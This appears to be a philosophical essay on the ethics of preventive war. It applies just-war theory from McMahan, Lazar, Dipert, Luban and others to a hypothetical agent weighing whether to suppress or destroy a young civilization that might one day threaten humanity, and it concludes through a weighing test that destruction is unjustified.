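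Planning can also be enough to make someone liable. The man whose diary sets out how he will kill his paralysed enemy has already begun a sequence of acts meant to end in murder, much as the law holds that conspirators have. McMahan goes further and argues that an intention alone can make someone liable. If a man decides to murder you next week, your risk of being murdered goes up, and he is to blame for that. If only killing him now will remove the risk, either he must die or you must live with a danger he wrongfully created. McMahan thinks justice requires that he, rather than you, bear the harm.

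Even a man who is still deciding whether to murder you may be liable to attack. Before he considered it, the chance that anyone would murder you was near zero, but while he deliberates it is 10%. McMahan asks why you should have to bear that risk to spare the person who created it, if this is the only time anyone can intervene.

Killing a man before he acts denies him the chance to change his mind. McMahan replies that an innocent person should not have to run a serious risk of murder to give someone else that chance. He admits that these cases are artificial, since nobody can detect an intention with no outward signs, and there is usually a milder way to prevent a murder that is not yet imminent.

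The man's case differs from that of the young civilization, even though his 10% may seem uncomfortably close to its 5% and many more lives are at stake in the civilization's case. He is liable because his own wrongful deliberation raised the risk, and nobody in the young civilization is deliberating about whether to destroy humanity.

McMahan's reasoning could count against humanity's agent. If destroying the young civilization would be murder, an agent that is seriously considering it has raised the risk to a billion innocent people, and so might itself be liable to preventive attack. An agent that only asks whether the act is permissible, and would drop the idea if it were not, has a good answer to this charge. But the young civilization might be unable to tell which of these agents it faced.

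### Soldiers who know nothing of the plan

Leaders plan wars of aggression, but a preventive war mostly kills soldiers. McMahan describes a case he calls the Unmobilized Military, in which a government is secretly preparing to start an unjust war in a year. Its soldiers are training on their bases and do not know about the plan. Assassinating the leaders would not help, because an unknown shadow government would replace them and would take the killings as proof that it was under attack. Only an attack on the soldiers can prevent the war.

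The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Walzer's book as the most prominent statement of the traditional view of just war. On that view, only people who threaten others are legitimate targets, which includes soldiers and excludes civilians. But soldiers drilling on a base in peacetime threaten nobody, so a preventive attack on them would have no legitimate targets.

Wearing a uniform is not enough to make a soldier liable to attack. McMahan asks us to imagine an American soldier who goes to a Swedish army base and kills a Swedish soldier. That would be murder, and it would wrong the victim even if the killer had orders. If the uniform counted only in wartime, McMahan observes, a government could strip foreign soldiers of their rights simply by declaring that its surprise attack was the first act of a war. If it had fired the same missiles in a careless test, the dead would have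 been innocent. Nor can one say, with Rousseau, that war takes place between states and that a guilty state makes all its soldiers liable, because civilians belong to the state too and would also be liable.

McMahan's own answer is that soldiers in peacetime are liable to preventive attack when three things are true of them:

- They chose to be in the armed forces, when they could foresee that this might lead to their fighting in an unjust war.
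- They would obey an order to fight in the war that their government is planning.
- Their government will give that order unless someone prevents it.

The choice to join matters because recruits commit themselves in advance, often by oath, to obey orders. When their leaders plot a war, that commitment increases the danger to the intended victims. Conscripts who gave in to threats may be blameless, but McMahan considers them responsible to some degree as long as they could have refused. Someone whom the state seized and forced into uniform would not be liable on this ground.

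Most soldiers would also very likely obey. A couple of years into the Iraq war, a US army colonel told McMahan that he firmly believed the war was unjust and despised the administration that had started it, but that he would still fight as well as he could if the army sent him.

In a long war against an aggressor with universal conscription, it may be certain that the enemy's oldest school pupils will be fighting within a few years. They may be as likely to become a threat as the soldiers in the Unmobilized Military. But unlike the soldiers, they are not liable to attack, because nothing they have chosen to do makes them likely to become a threat.

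McMahan finished his chapter while the Syrian army was killing protesters, and he applies the account to that case. Suppose someone learned one evening that President Assad had ordered a particular unit to attack neighbourhoods in Hama, that the unit would receive the order in the morning, and that the only chance to strike the unit was that night. McMahan thinks its members would be liable to that strike, although they did not yet know what they were going to do.

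Soldiers can also be liable to different degrees. McMahan compares recruits who joined the army of an aggressive dictatorship with recruits who joined the army of a democracy with no recent record of aggression. The dictator's soldiers could expect unjust orders, so they are more responsible for the danger they now pose. A threat just grave enough to justify a preventive attack on them would not justify one on the democracy's soldiers.

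### The conscientious driver

McMahan argues that people can lose their right to life without doing anything wrong. He gives the case of a conscientious driver who keeps her car in good condition and drives carefully. On her way to the cinema, an event she could not have anticipated sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do so. The driver is not to blame, but she chose to drive, which carries a small, known risk of killing an innocent person, so it is fairer that she should die, since one of them has to.

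A person might join the army to protect innocent people, which is a better reason than the driver had for a merely permissible trip to the cinema. McMahan believes that people who act with moral justification do not become liable to defensive attack, so he has to explain why such a recruit could be liable.

He does so with a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An act is justified in the evidence-relative sense if it is justified given the evidence available to the person who does it, and in the fact-relative sense if it is justified given how things really are. For example, a nurse might give a patient medicine from a bottle labelled as the right drug, unaware that the factory had filled it with poison. Her act would be justified relative to her evidence, but not relative to the facts.

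A recruit whose respectable government turns out to be planning aggression is like the nurse. McMahan thinks the recruit is blameless given his evidence, but would avoid liability only if the facts justified his conduct. Other philosophers hold that acting reasonably on one's evidence is enough to avoid liability.

On McMahan's view, humanity's agent could also become liable through an honest mistake. If it attacked people who were not liable, its good evidence would excuse it, but they would still have the right to fight back. The philosopher Jonathan Quong reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which the legal scholar Larry Alexander discusses in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*. In Quong's example, a murderer has escaped from prison, and his innocent identical twin knocks at a stranger's door to ask for help. The resident reasonably takes him for the murderer and lunges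 at him with a knife. Quong considers the resident liable to defensive force because he is treating the twin as someone who has lost his rights. Alexander disagrees and sees only a tragic conflict between two innocent people.

### Luck and choices not yet made

One objection is that this makes liability a matter of luck. Two groups of recruits may have had the same motives and evidence, yet one may be liable only because its government later began planning an unjust war. McMahan points out that people who joined a notoriously aggressive army are not liable if its leaders have secretly given up aggression, while people who joined a peaceful country's army are liable if its leaders have secretly taken it up. He replies that bad luck alone never makes anyone liable, because the liable soldiers also chose to run the risk and would in fact obey.

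But the soldiers have not yet chosen whether to obey. They have yet to receive the order, and each of them could still refuse it, whereas the driver's car is already out of control and nothing she decides now will help the pedestrian. McMahan says it is statistically certain that nearly all of the soldiers will fight. That may be true, but a prediction of more than 99% did not make the boy in the Future Killer Case liable. McMahan therefore has to rely on the soldiers' earlier decision to enlist, which they may have made under threat or for admirable reasons, long before there was any plan for war.

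In Alexander's view, only culpable people are liable to preventive force, so a blameless choice cannot make someone liable. He agrees with McMahan that a culpable intention is enough, so someone lying in wait for her victim is an aggressor even if she is not moving. But he thinks McMahan overlooks the fact that the driver and the pedestrian can each impose a risk on the other. A pedestrian who walks near the road with a device that can blow up cars, and who is ready to use it, imposes a foreseeable risk on careful drivers. If choosing a slightly risky activity makes the driver liable, it ought to make the pedestrian liable too.

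Alexander imagines a dictator who intends to launch a nuclear missile at the United States at noon. The soldier about to start his shift at the silo expects an uneventful day, but the regime has brainwashed him so thoroughly that he will launch the missile if told to. An American team can stop him only by shooting him before he goes in. Alexander thinks the team may shoot him, but only as a lesser evil, because his death would prevent a nuclear attack. If the soldier were going to kill just one person, Alexander thinks no one, including the intended victim, would be justified in shooting him, although the victim might have an excuse.

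The disagreement affects how many people a defender may kill. As McMahan explains, a defender may be permitted to kill liable attackers who far outnumber their victims. If the people killed are not liable, the number saved has to exceed the number killed, and substantially so if the defender kills them as a means.

### Is responsibility the right test?

Seth Lazar (2010) argues in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that McMahan cannot apply his own test consistently. McMahan once held that people were liable to attack only if they were culpable, and conceded that just wars might then be impossible in practice, because many soldiers on the unjust side have good excuses. He now holds that a person can be liable through a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to an unjust threat, even if he was not at fault.

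Civilians make choices like that too when they pay taxes, vote, give the war legitimacy or teach mathematics to future gunners. And many soldiers contribute very little. Lazar gives the example of a US Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, which has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the people on board never attack anyone directly.

Lazar concludes that McMahan faces a dilemma. If a small degree of responsibility is enough to make someone a legitimate target, a great many civilians are legitimate targets, and little prevents total war. If a high degree is needed, many soldiers are not legitimate targets, and since nobody on a battlefield can tell which ones, no war could be fought justly in practice.

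McMahan's treatment of preventive war makes the problem worse. He allows attacks on blameless soldiers who, as Lazar sees it, have not yet contributed to any threat. Lazar asks why McMahan is so lenient towards civilians who do contribute and are often partly to blame. McMahan argues that lethal force has to be proportionate to a person's degree of responsibility, and that killing civilians is almost never an effective way to stop a war. Lazar thinks McMahan applies a stricter standard to soldiers than to civilians.

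The philosopher Victor Tadros finds the requirement of responsibility too restrictive in *Duty and Liability* (2012). In one of his examples, a person fails in a duty to rescue a child. Tadros suggests that others may then harm that person if that is necessary to save the child, perhaps even more severely than taking a finger. The person could have avoided the harm by carrying out the rescue. On this view, people can be liable because they refused a burden they had a duty to bear, whether or not they created the danger.

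Tadros also thinks McMahan can answer Lazar's argument and still protect civilians by distinguishing between removing a threat that someone poses and using someone to deal with a threat from elsewhere. Bombing taxpayers to frighten their government would be using them. This seems to be McMahan's best reply, but it relies on an added principle about using people, which suggests that responsibility alone cannot determine who may be attacked.

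### Who would be liable

Nobody in the young civilization is liable today. Suppose that in a hundred years 1,000 of its leaders begin planning to exterminate humanity. They would be liable once they started planning and, on McMahan's view, as soon as they formed the intention or began to consider it seriously. Humanity's agent would be permitted to kill them if that would prevent the attack and nothing milder would.

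The rest of the population would not be liable merely for belonging to the civilization, since people do not choose the one they are born into. On McMahan's conditions, those who had joined its armed forces might be liable if they would obey the order. If Lazar is right about the consequences of a low threshold, those who knowingly helped to pay for the plan might be liable too. But ordinary people who knew nothing of the plan and had no part in carrying it out would keep their rights.

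McMahan does sometimes allow an attack that kills innocent people along with the liable. A pilot may bomb hundreds of soldiers on their way to a vicious siege even if they are holding a few civilian hostages, and even if they have dressed the hostages in uniform so that he cannot pick them out. The number of innocent deaths must be proportionate to the importance of stopping the soldiers. If the only way to kill the 1,000 leaders were to destroy a planet of a billion people, and nobody else had joined in, 999,999 of every million dead would be innocent, so the leaders' liability would add almost nothing to the case for destroying it.

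The young civilization's children have an even stronger claim to be left alone than the school pupils, because most of them would probably never fight anyone. Today's adults are hardly more liable, since they will have died before their civilization reaches parity. McMahan similarly points out that soldiers who will have left the army before an unjust war begins are not liable, because they will take no part in it.

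A defender of suppression might appeal to the conscientious driver instead. Like her, a people that takes up nuclear physics or spaceflight chooses an activity that could end in disaster for others. But the pedestrian may kill the driver only when her car is heading for him. The fact that a few journeys end badly does not permit him to shoot her in her garage. If the 5% estimate is accurate, 95 out of 100 civilizations like this one would never destroy humanity. An agent that attacked all 100 would be wrong about the danger in 95 cases, and in the other five it would kill the ancestors of the people responsible. Alexander's point about risk also applies here, since humanity's own growth endangers the young civilization, and humanity could destroy it today.

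Merely looking dangerous would not make the young civilization liable either. McMahan imagines a man who loves horror films and whose friends hire an actor to burst in on him dressed as a killer. The man reasonably believes he is about to die and shoots the actor. McMahan finds it hard to accept that the actor was liable to be killed, because he posed no threat, even though he deliberately created the man's belief. If the young civilization had alarmed humanity's agent only by prospering, it would have done far less than the actor to bring an attack on itself.

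Tadros's approach might permit a little more. The young civilization could have a duty to accept modest inspections if they would make humanity much safer, and it might then be liable to have them imposed on it. But a duty to let itself be destroyed seems implausible.

An artificial mind with a dangerous disposition that it never chose is much like the boy in the Future Killer Case, since its training gave it the disposition as his genes gave him his. McMahan supposes that the boy may be fully rational and unusually clever, which makes him more dangerous but no more liable. Intelligence would therefore not make the artificial mind liable either. A readiness to obey wrongful orders would not make it liable, because most people share that readiness. In Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments in the 1960s, most people were strongly disposed to hurt someone when an apparent authority told them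 to, and McMahan denies that this makes most people liable to preventive attack. A mind built to obey a government that is plotting aggression would be like a conscript, except that it would never have had a civilian life.

On McMahan's account, the mind could become liable by forming an intention to kill people wrongfully, provided that it was a responsible agent. Lazar explains that McMahan's standard for responsibility requires some self-control and a capacity for rational choice. A decision to kill when the opportunity arises is an intention, while a trained tendency to do the same thing in the same circumstances is only a disposition. An observer might be unable to tell the two apart until the opportunity came. If the mind were not a responsible agent, it could not be liable. If it were not a person either, it might have no right to life that liability could remove, and the case for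 restraining it or switching it off would not depend on its guilt.

The people who built the mind may be more responsible for the threat than the mind is. Lazar describes a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he plans to attack his former boss. She is blameless, but on McMahan's theory she bears some responsibility for the attack, because she chose to sell something that she knew people might misuse. Lazar finds it counterintuitive that this could entitle the victim to use her as a human shield. Developers who knew that their training methods could produce a murderous disposition would be at least as responsible as she is. Their responsibility would not permit anyone to kill them when switching off the system would remove the danger. But if the mind is a person, its developers cannot use McMahan's idea of fairness to justify making it bear all the harm from a risk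 that they chose to take.

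## The view that a grave enough danger justifies harming the innocent

If the people of the young civilization are not liable to attack, they keep their right not to be attacked, and anyone who wants to suppress them must argue that the danger to humanity outweighs that right. Most people accept this kind of argument in small matters. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) imagines a man who rushes to save an infant at the edge of a precipice and knocks over a bystander, who bruises his ribs. The bystander has done nothing to lose his right not to be knocked down, but the rescuer is justified in infringing it, though he still owes the bystander an apology or some compensation.

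Some people think the same reasoning can justify killing the innocent if the danger is grave enough. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argued that a country may deliberately kill innocent people in a "supreme emergency", when it faces imminent and catastrophic defeat. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have met this standard early in the Second World War, but not later. The young civilization could not create such an emergency for another two centuries.

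### What the agent would owe

McMahan discusses a man who has fallen into a diabetic coma through no fault of his own and will die without insulin. If you have none, McMahan thinks you may steal it from someone who has plenty. You then owe the owner compensation. It might be fairer for the diabetic to pay, since he benefited, but if he does not volunteer, you still owe it. *Compensating beneficiaries* similarly argues that military interventions can create a duty to compensate even when the harm they did was the lesser evil, though the cost need not fall on those who intervened. If humanity's agent suppressed the young civilization for humanity's sake, humanity could owe that civilization compensation.

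Humanity might be able to compensate the victims of some measures, for example by sending medicine and food to a people it had confined to their planet, but it could not compensate people it had killed. Bazargan-Forward argues in *Compensation and Necessity in War* that a military strike can become impermissible afterwards if those who carried it out fail in their duty to compensate its innocent victims. An agent that intended to leave no survivors would know in advance that there would be nobody to compensate.

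Rodin thinks this is a reason not to kill in the first place. If you burn an acre of your neighbour's land to keep a wildfire from engulfing five, his right survives as a claim to payment, but he has no such claim if you kill him. Rodin thinks this helps explain why burning the acre may be justified but intentionally killing one innocent person to save five is not. In the English case of *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court rejected a defence of necessity from two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten the cabin boy, although it was reasonable to think they would all have died otherwise.

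The standard is lower when the death is a side effect. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Rodin notes that discussions of this case usually assume that justifying the one death requires saving five lives. McMahan gives no ratio, but he too requires a larger margin when the killing is intended. Destroying the young civilization would be intended killing, so holding humanity's agent to a ratio of five to one is lenient.

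McMahan and Rodin also disagree about whether the victims may resist. McMahan thinks the owner of the insulin may not use force against the justified thief, and suggests that a justified attacker may never be liable to defensive force. On that view, if destroying the young civilization were the lesser evil, its people would have no right to kill to stop it. Rodin thinks a person can be liable to defensive harm even when his act is justified as the lesser evil. Rodin's view seems more plausible when the victims would lose their lives rather than some spare insulin.

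### Is extinction bad enough?

McMahan thinks only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify a preventive war on innocent people, and human extinction is a danger of that size. In the case of the young civilization, a 5% chance that 10 billion people will die amounts to 500 million expected deaths. If a war that killed one million innocent people would remove that danger, the expected number saved would be 500 times the number killed. But destroying the young civilization would kill a billion people, twice the expected number saved, so it would be unjustified even if killing were no worse than letting die.

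Bostrom describes a case in which force is easier to justify in *Existential Risks* (2002). Suppose a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, a defence against them would be much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Bostrom thinks responsible states should first try to persuade everyone to accept regulation and monitoring. If a state still refuses, he thinks the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on violating its sovereignty. The attackers should use no more force than necessary, and perhaps they should compensate the country's population, since many citizens will have had little part in their leaders' decision.

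In Bostrom's example, failure to act would soon lead to catastrophe "with high probability". He also regards a state's decision to go ahead without regulation as an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The young civilization has made no such decision. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require killing a whole people, since the attackers only need to control a technology.

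### Dipert and the problem of knowledge

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, is more willing than McMahan to accept preventive wars. He thinks most resistance to them comes from doubt that anyone can know enough about a future attack, but he thinks a government can in rare cases.

Dipert asks you to imagine a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. You learn from a delivery driver that the neighbour has received a devastating weapon, such as a mortar, against which you have no defence. The police will not help, and you don't know whether he will attack tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may attack the neighbour first, even though this will probably kill him.

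In another example, a nation knows, as surely as if it had a mathematical proof, that a second nation will attack it in two years. Only attacking now would prevent this, and it would save many lives. Dipert thinks the first nation would be permitted, and probably obligated, to attack. In his view, if the danger is clear enough, it doesn't matter that it is not yet present.

The neighbour would be liable on McMahan's account, so the neighbour's case does not show that one may attack the innocent. The case of the two nations is more relevant, because some of those killed would presumably be innocent. But Dipert also requires that the expected attack be unjustified, and in the case he sets out most fully, striking early kills few people on either side. He shows that force is not ruled out just because the expected attack is far off, but not how many innocent people a government may kill.

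Dipert says that, very roughly, the justification for a preventive war increases with the product of the probability of an enemy attack, the harm the attack would do and the danger of waiting. Each of these must also exceed some minimum. Waiting usually allows a government to gather information and correct its mistakes, so the earlier it wants to strike, the stronger its evidence must be. In the case of the young civilization, the possible harm is enormous, but the probability of an attack is low and the danger of waiting another decade is close to zero.

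He thinks the evidence must make the threat "all but certain". A graver threat lowers that standard a little, but evidence that is only "somewhat likely" to be right is never enough. In the case of the 2003 Iraq war, he thinks it was rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it turned out to have none. But he is not convinced that chemical weapons alone were a grave enough threat, and the evidence for biological or nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of the standard.

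Dipert ran computer simulations to estimate roughly how accurate a policy of preventive war would have to be. In them, two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. The basic strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, with occasional unprovoked attacks and ceasefires. Preventive players also struck when their opponent was about to attack, and sometimes struck by mistake when it was not. They often did better than tit-for-tat players, and under some settings total destruction was lower. But total destruction rose once mistaken strikes went much above 10%. Dipert takes this as a hint that a policy of preventive war should be right about 90% of the time, though he says the figure depends heavily on the payoffs.

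This is weak evidence about destroying civilizations, because the players in the simulation survived every attack and could make peace afterwards. If the 90% figure did apply, the agent would fall far short of that figure, because it would be mistaken in 95% of cases like this one.

Dipert also proposes asking how much conflict there would be if every nation launched preventive wars in the same circumstances. He thinks some policies of preventive war would reduce the number of wars, because an aggressor that knows nobody will strike first can arm safely until it attacks. But a policy of destroying any younger civilization with a 5% chance of becoming a destroyer does badly by his standard, because if every advanced civilization followed it, an older neighbour might well have destroyed humanity long ago.

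### A weighing test

McMahan says the harm averted must substantially exceed the harm done, and Dipert offers only a rough proportion. The following test is not theirs or any other author's, but it puts the idea of a necessity justification into a form that allows calculation. A harmful measure passes if

m × Δp × V(humanity) ≥ k × c × V(rival)

The symbols have these meanings:

- V(humanity) and V(rival) are the value of what each side stands to lose, such as the lives of its members.
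- Δp is the fall in the risk of humanity's destruction, compared with the best less harmful option.
- c is the share of the rival's good that the measure would destroy, from 0 to 1.
- k is the factor by which the harm averted must exceed the harm done.
- m is any extra weight given to humans, with m = 1 for an impartial agent.

Suppose that destroying the young civilization would eliminate the 5% risk and that nothing milder would reduce it. Then Δp is 0.05 and c is 1. Let k be 5, as in the usual reading of the trolley problem. If we count only living people, the left side is m × 0.05 × 10 billion, or 500 million times m, and the right side is 5 × 1 billion, or 5 billion. The strike passes only if m is at least 10.

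If both civilizations have equally valuable long futures, V cancels out. That leaves 0.05m ≥ 5, so m must be at least 100.

| What counts | Weight needed if k = 1 | Weight needed if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Living persons only | 2 | 10 |
| Equally valuable long futures | 20 | 100 |

If k is 5, a weight of 10 would allow the agent to kill two innocent outsiders to save one human, and a weight of 100 would allow it to kill twenty. Only a very strong prerogative would permit that.

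With k still at 5, an impartial agent could pass the test on living persons only if the strike reduced the risk by at least 50 percentage points. With equal futures it could not pass at all, because even if destruction were certain, the left side would be 1 and the right side 5.

Limited measures pass the test much more easily. Suppose that wrecking one weapons plant destroyed a thousandth of the rival's good and reduced the risk by one percentage point. Counting only living persons, the expected saving would be 100 million lives, against a weighted loss equivalent to 5 million. If the two sides' futures were counted instead and were equal in value, the expected saving would still be twice the weighted loss. So people who accept necessity justifications can reject destroying the young civilization and still allow some suppression.

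### When both futures are vast

Defenders of early force often appeal to the people who would never live if humanity died out. Suppose humanity's future would contain 10 trillion people. A 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 500 billion lives, which is 100 times the 5 billion on the other side of the test. Even an agent that gave humans no extra weight would seem to have an overwhelming case for striking.

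But that calculation counts humanity's descendants and ignores the rival's. If the young civilization's future would also contain 10 trillion people, the right side rises to 50 trillion and the strike fails the test by a factor of 100. The result is the same whatever the expected size of the two futures, as long as they are equal. Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone "acting out of concern for humankind as a whole". An agent with only that concern could leave out the rival's future, but an impartial agent would have to count it.

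If the agent waits, there is a 95% chance that both civilizations survive and a 5% chance that only the rival does. If it strikes, only humanity survives. Even the worst result of waiting leaves one civilization, as a completely successful strike would, so an agent that did not care which civilization survived would have no reason to strike.

A defender could reply that a civilization capable of exterminating humanity would probably have a worse future than humanity's. That is plausible, but if each good future is worth 1 and an exterminator's future is worth nothing, waiting still has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, compared with 1 for striking. Striking would have the better expected outcome only if the exterminator's future were more than 18 times as bad as humanity's would be good.

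Another reply is that the universe has limited room, so destroying the rival might not reduce the total number of future people if humanity would eventually use the space the rival would have taken. But if the rival destroyed humanity, it could likewise use humanity's share. The future would hold about as many people either way, so an impartial agent would still have no reason to kill a billion people now.

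The agent may also be unable to count the extra room as a benefit at all. Rodin imagines a surgeon who speeds through town to get home on time, reasoning that if he kills a pedestrian he can use the organs to save a patient. Rodin argues that this benefit cannot help justify the risk, because it comes from the harm that needs justifying. He is discussing unintended harm, but the rule for deliberate killing is very unlikely to be more permissive.

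The strike might still pass if the rival's future were much less valuable than humanity's. With m at 1 and k at 5, the rival's future would have to be worth no more than a hundredth as much. The agent would have trouble showing this. It fears the young civilization because that civilization will become as powerful as humanity, and a civilization that powerful could probably also settle other worlds and support an enormous population.

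### Tiny probabilities of enormous loss

Weighing harms by their probability can lead to fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Suppose humanity's future would contain 10 trillion people, and killing one innocent person is justified if it saves five lives in expectation. An agent would then be justified in killing someone to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 2 trillion. It could probably invent a story about how almost anyone might cause extinction, with that much chance of being true.

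*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* addresses Torres' charge that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, justifies mass murder. The essay argues that mass surveillance of individuals would bring too little benefit to be justified, because the main existential risks come from state militaries and large companies. One could reply similarly about killing, since in practice there is usually a better way to respond to a risk than to kill innocent people. But that reply makes the wrongness of killing them depend on whether a better option exists.

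Some defenders would ignore probabilities below a certain level, such as one in a million. This blocks the most absurd cases, but it is awkward when a risk is spread across many people. If ten thousand people each had a one in two million chance of destroying humanity, they would together pose a risk of about 0.5%, and the agent would ignore each of them. Dipert's minimum probability is far higher and would rule out these killings more firmly, but it would also forbid acting on some dangers that many people would want a government to address.

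A better reply is that tiny probabilities often cancel out. A stranger chosen at random might have descendants who destroy humanity, but he might equally have descendants who save it. Without evidence that one is more likely, killing him does not reduce the expected risk. This reply fails if there is slight evidence against him, so anyone who wants to protect him then must appeal to a right that small probabilities of disaster cannot override.

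Fanaticism is less of a problem for the case against the young civilization, because 5% is not a tiny probability. But suppressing the civilization would also do enormous harm, and an agent that counts both futures cannot change the answer by imagining that both are larger.

### Destruction cannot be undone

The test compares a strike with less harmful options, including waiting and watching. Waiting is less harmful because the agent may still be able to act if it learns that the young civilization is becoming dangerous, but it cannot undo the civilization's destruction if it later learns that the civilization would have remained peaceful.

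If a strike a century from now would be just as effective as one today, striking today would not reduce the risk any further. Δp would be zero, and the strike would not pass however much weight human lives were given. If waiting would raise the risk to humanity by one percentage point, perhaps because the civilization might hide or spread, Δp would be 0.01. Counting living persons with k at 5, m would have to be at least 50 instead of 10.

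Defenders of early force reply that extinction cannot be undone either. Bostrom warns against waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end". The argument is strong in his assembler case, where the technology is about to spread and a single release could be fatal. It is much weaker for the young civilization, which will be unable to threaten humanity for a very long time. The agent would also certainly cause one irreversible loss to prevent another that will probably never happen.

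The reply becomes stronger as the two sides approach parity. At some point the agent may have to act or lose the ability to do so, and it may still be unsure what the other side will do. The test permits force at that point only if the risk is high enough, or the measure mild enough, that the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the weighted loss it causes.

### What the rival might contribute

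A civilization that can destroy humanity can probably also help it. It might discover a cure or a new source of energy, or prevent a disaster that humans could not handle alone. If its survival gave humanity a 5% chance of being saved from an extinction that would otherwise happen, that would cancel the 5% chance that it destroys humanity, and Δp would fall to zero.

Defenders can answer that most benefits of this kind matter less than survival. Humanity can live without a new source of energy, and it might eventually discover one itself. That is a good reason not to treat the loss of every benefit as equal to a risk of extinction. But it does not apply to help in surviving, which humanity may need more than protection from the young civilization. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster for humanity below 25%, and he believed the greatest risks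 came from humanity's own technology.

An impartial agent would have a further reason to keep both civilizations. Suppose each has a 25% chance of ruining itself, and the two risks are independent. If the agent destroys the young civilization, there is a 25% chance that neither will have a good future. If the agent leaves it alone, the chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, though wars between the two would raise this a little. A defender may object that this is no comfort to humans, who want their own descendants to survive rather than somebody else's. That is true, but it is an argument for giving humans extra weight, which an impartial agent would not accept.

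## The view that early force needs public rules and outside judges

A government that fears its neighbour is badly placed to judge how dangerous the neighbour is. Even if a grave enough danger can justify harming innocent people, frightened governments will sometimes see such a danger where there is none, and ambitious ones will pretend to see one. Some philosophers therefore ask which rule about early force would work best if governments generally followed it, and who should decide whether a case falls under the rule.

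### Judging the rule rather than the act

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, considers a general rule that would allow a state to strike first whenever fighting now would be better for it than waiting until an attack is imminent. He judges the rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time, and he thinks it would lead to far too many wars.

Governments could abuse such a rule by exaggerating threats, but Luban gives more weight to objections that apply even to honest governments. Reasonable people disagree about remote dangers, and people seldom think rationally when the stakes are very high. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the feared attack would have come. Even the other side's leaders may not know what they would have decided a few years later.

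The rule would also create new threats, because giving India permission to attack Pakistan would make Pakistan more afraid and so more dangerous to India. Ordinary decisions about weapons programmes, alliances and bases would become grounds for war. Even Henry Kissinger, who Luban notes was no dove, warned before the Iraq war against making prevention a universal principle.

A defender of the general rule may ask how many wars are too many, since an early war might prevent a larger one. Luban concedes that nobody can test this by experiment, so he relies on history. He says that states which went to war whenever it suited them devastated Europe in the twentieth century. This evidence is only suggestive, because those states were not trying to follow a rule limited to real threats.

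### A narrow rule against rogue states

Luban does not think that early force is always wrong. If Britain and France had attacked Germany in 1935 or 1936, they might have prevented a world war, and Hitler had made no secret of his love of violence. Luban therefore defends a much narrower rule, with these conditions:

- The target is a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten others.
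- The state that strikes is the likely victim. Iraqi weapons might have given Iran or Israel a case for war, but not the United States or Britain.
- An attack is very probable because of the target's actual policies and intentions.
- The feared harm is an armed attack on people's basic rights. Otherwise Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor by the danger that the US Navy posed to its imports.

The third condition keeps a state from justifying a strike by looking far enough ahead that an attack becomes likely. Suppose a neighbour has a 10% chance of attacking in any given year, and a state may strike once the chance of an attack reaches 80%. The chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. At 1% a year it would take about 160 years, so almost any lasting neighbour would eventually become a permitted target. Luban replies that a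 10% yearly risk suggests the neighbour does not intend to attack. The cumulative risk grows only because something might go wrong or somebody might have a change of heart, and he does not think these possibilities justify a war.

The 5% chance in the case of the young civilization is a possibility of this kind. Humanity would be the right party to act, as the likely victim, but it would have no rogue state to act against.

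Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks Luban underestimates how far permission to strike early makes rivals dangerous to each other. When states generally accept that nobody may use force first, each can expect the others to wait, which makes it safer to wait too. Permission to strike early removes that assurance. Shue describes Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which is not quite fair, since Luban's rule would not have let the United States invade Iraq.

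Shue allows one exception, for enemies who will attack as soon as they can whatever anyone else does. Threatening them gives them no new reason to attack, although it may make a complacent enemy desperate. But whoever makes the threat must identify these enemies precisely and not keep changing the list. A vague preventive threat encourages attacks, because it gives everyone who might be on the list a reason to strike first. Vagueness can help deterrence, however, because an opponent who is unsure what would trigger retaliation may act more cautiously.

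Shue gives an example of how quickly a list can grow. In September 2003 John Bolton, a senior US arms control official, said that whether Iraq had possessed forbidden weapons wasn't really the issue, and pointed to the scientists Saddam Hussein had kept on. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons.

A known policy of attacking young civilizations would give all of them a reason to hide, to arm, and to strike as soon as they could. Suppose the policy doubled the danger from each one that escaped, from 5% to 10%. Humanity's agent would then have to catch more than half of them just to leave humanity as safe as before. Shue's exception might cover an artificial mind already set on killing humans whatever they did, but not one that would leave humans alone if they left it alone.

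### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

Luban's narrow rule leaves the threatened state to decide who counts as a rogue. Buchanan and Keohane want to take that decision out of its hands. They reject four existing positions:

- The just war blanket prohibition rules out preventive force altogether, whatever inaction might cost.
- The legal status quo permits it only when the Security Council agrees. A single veto can therefore block a justified war, and nobody has to answer for authorizing an unjustified one.
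- The national interest view lets a state do whatever serves its own interests, so foreigners' rights carry no weight of their own.
- The expanded right of self-defence, which they associate with the American strategy of 2002, lets a state strike alone at threats that are not imminent, with little protection against error or abuse.

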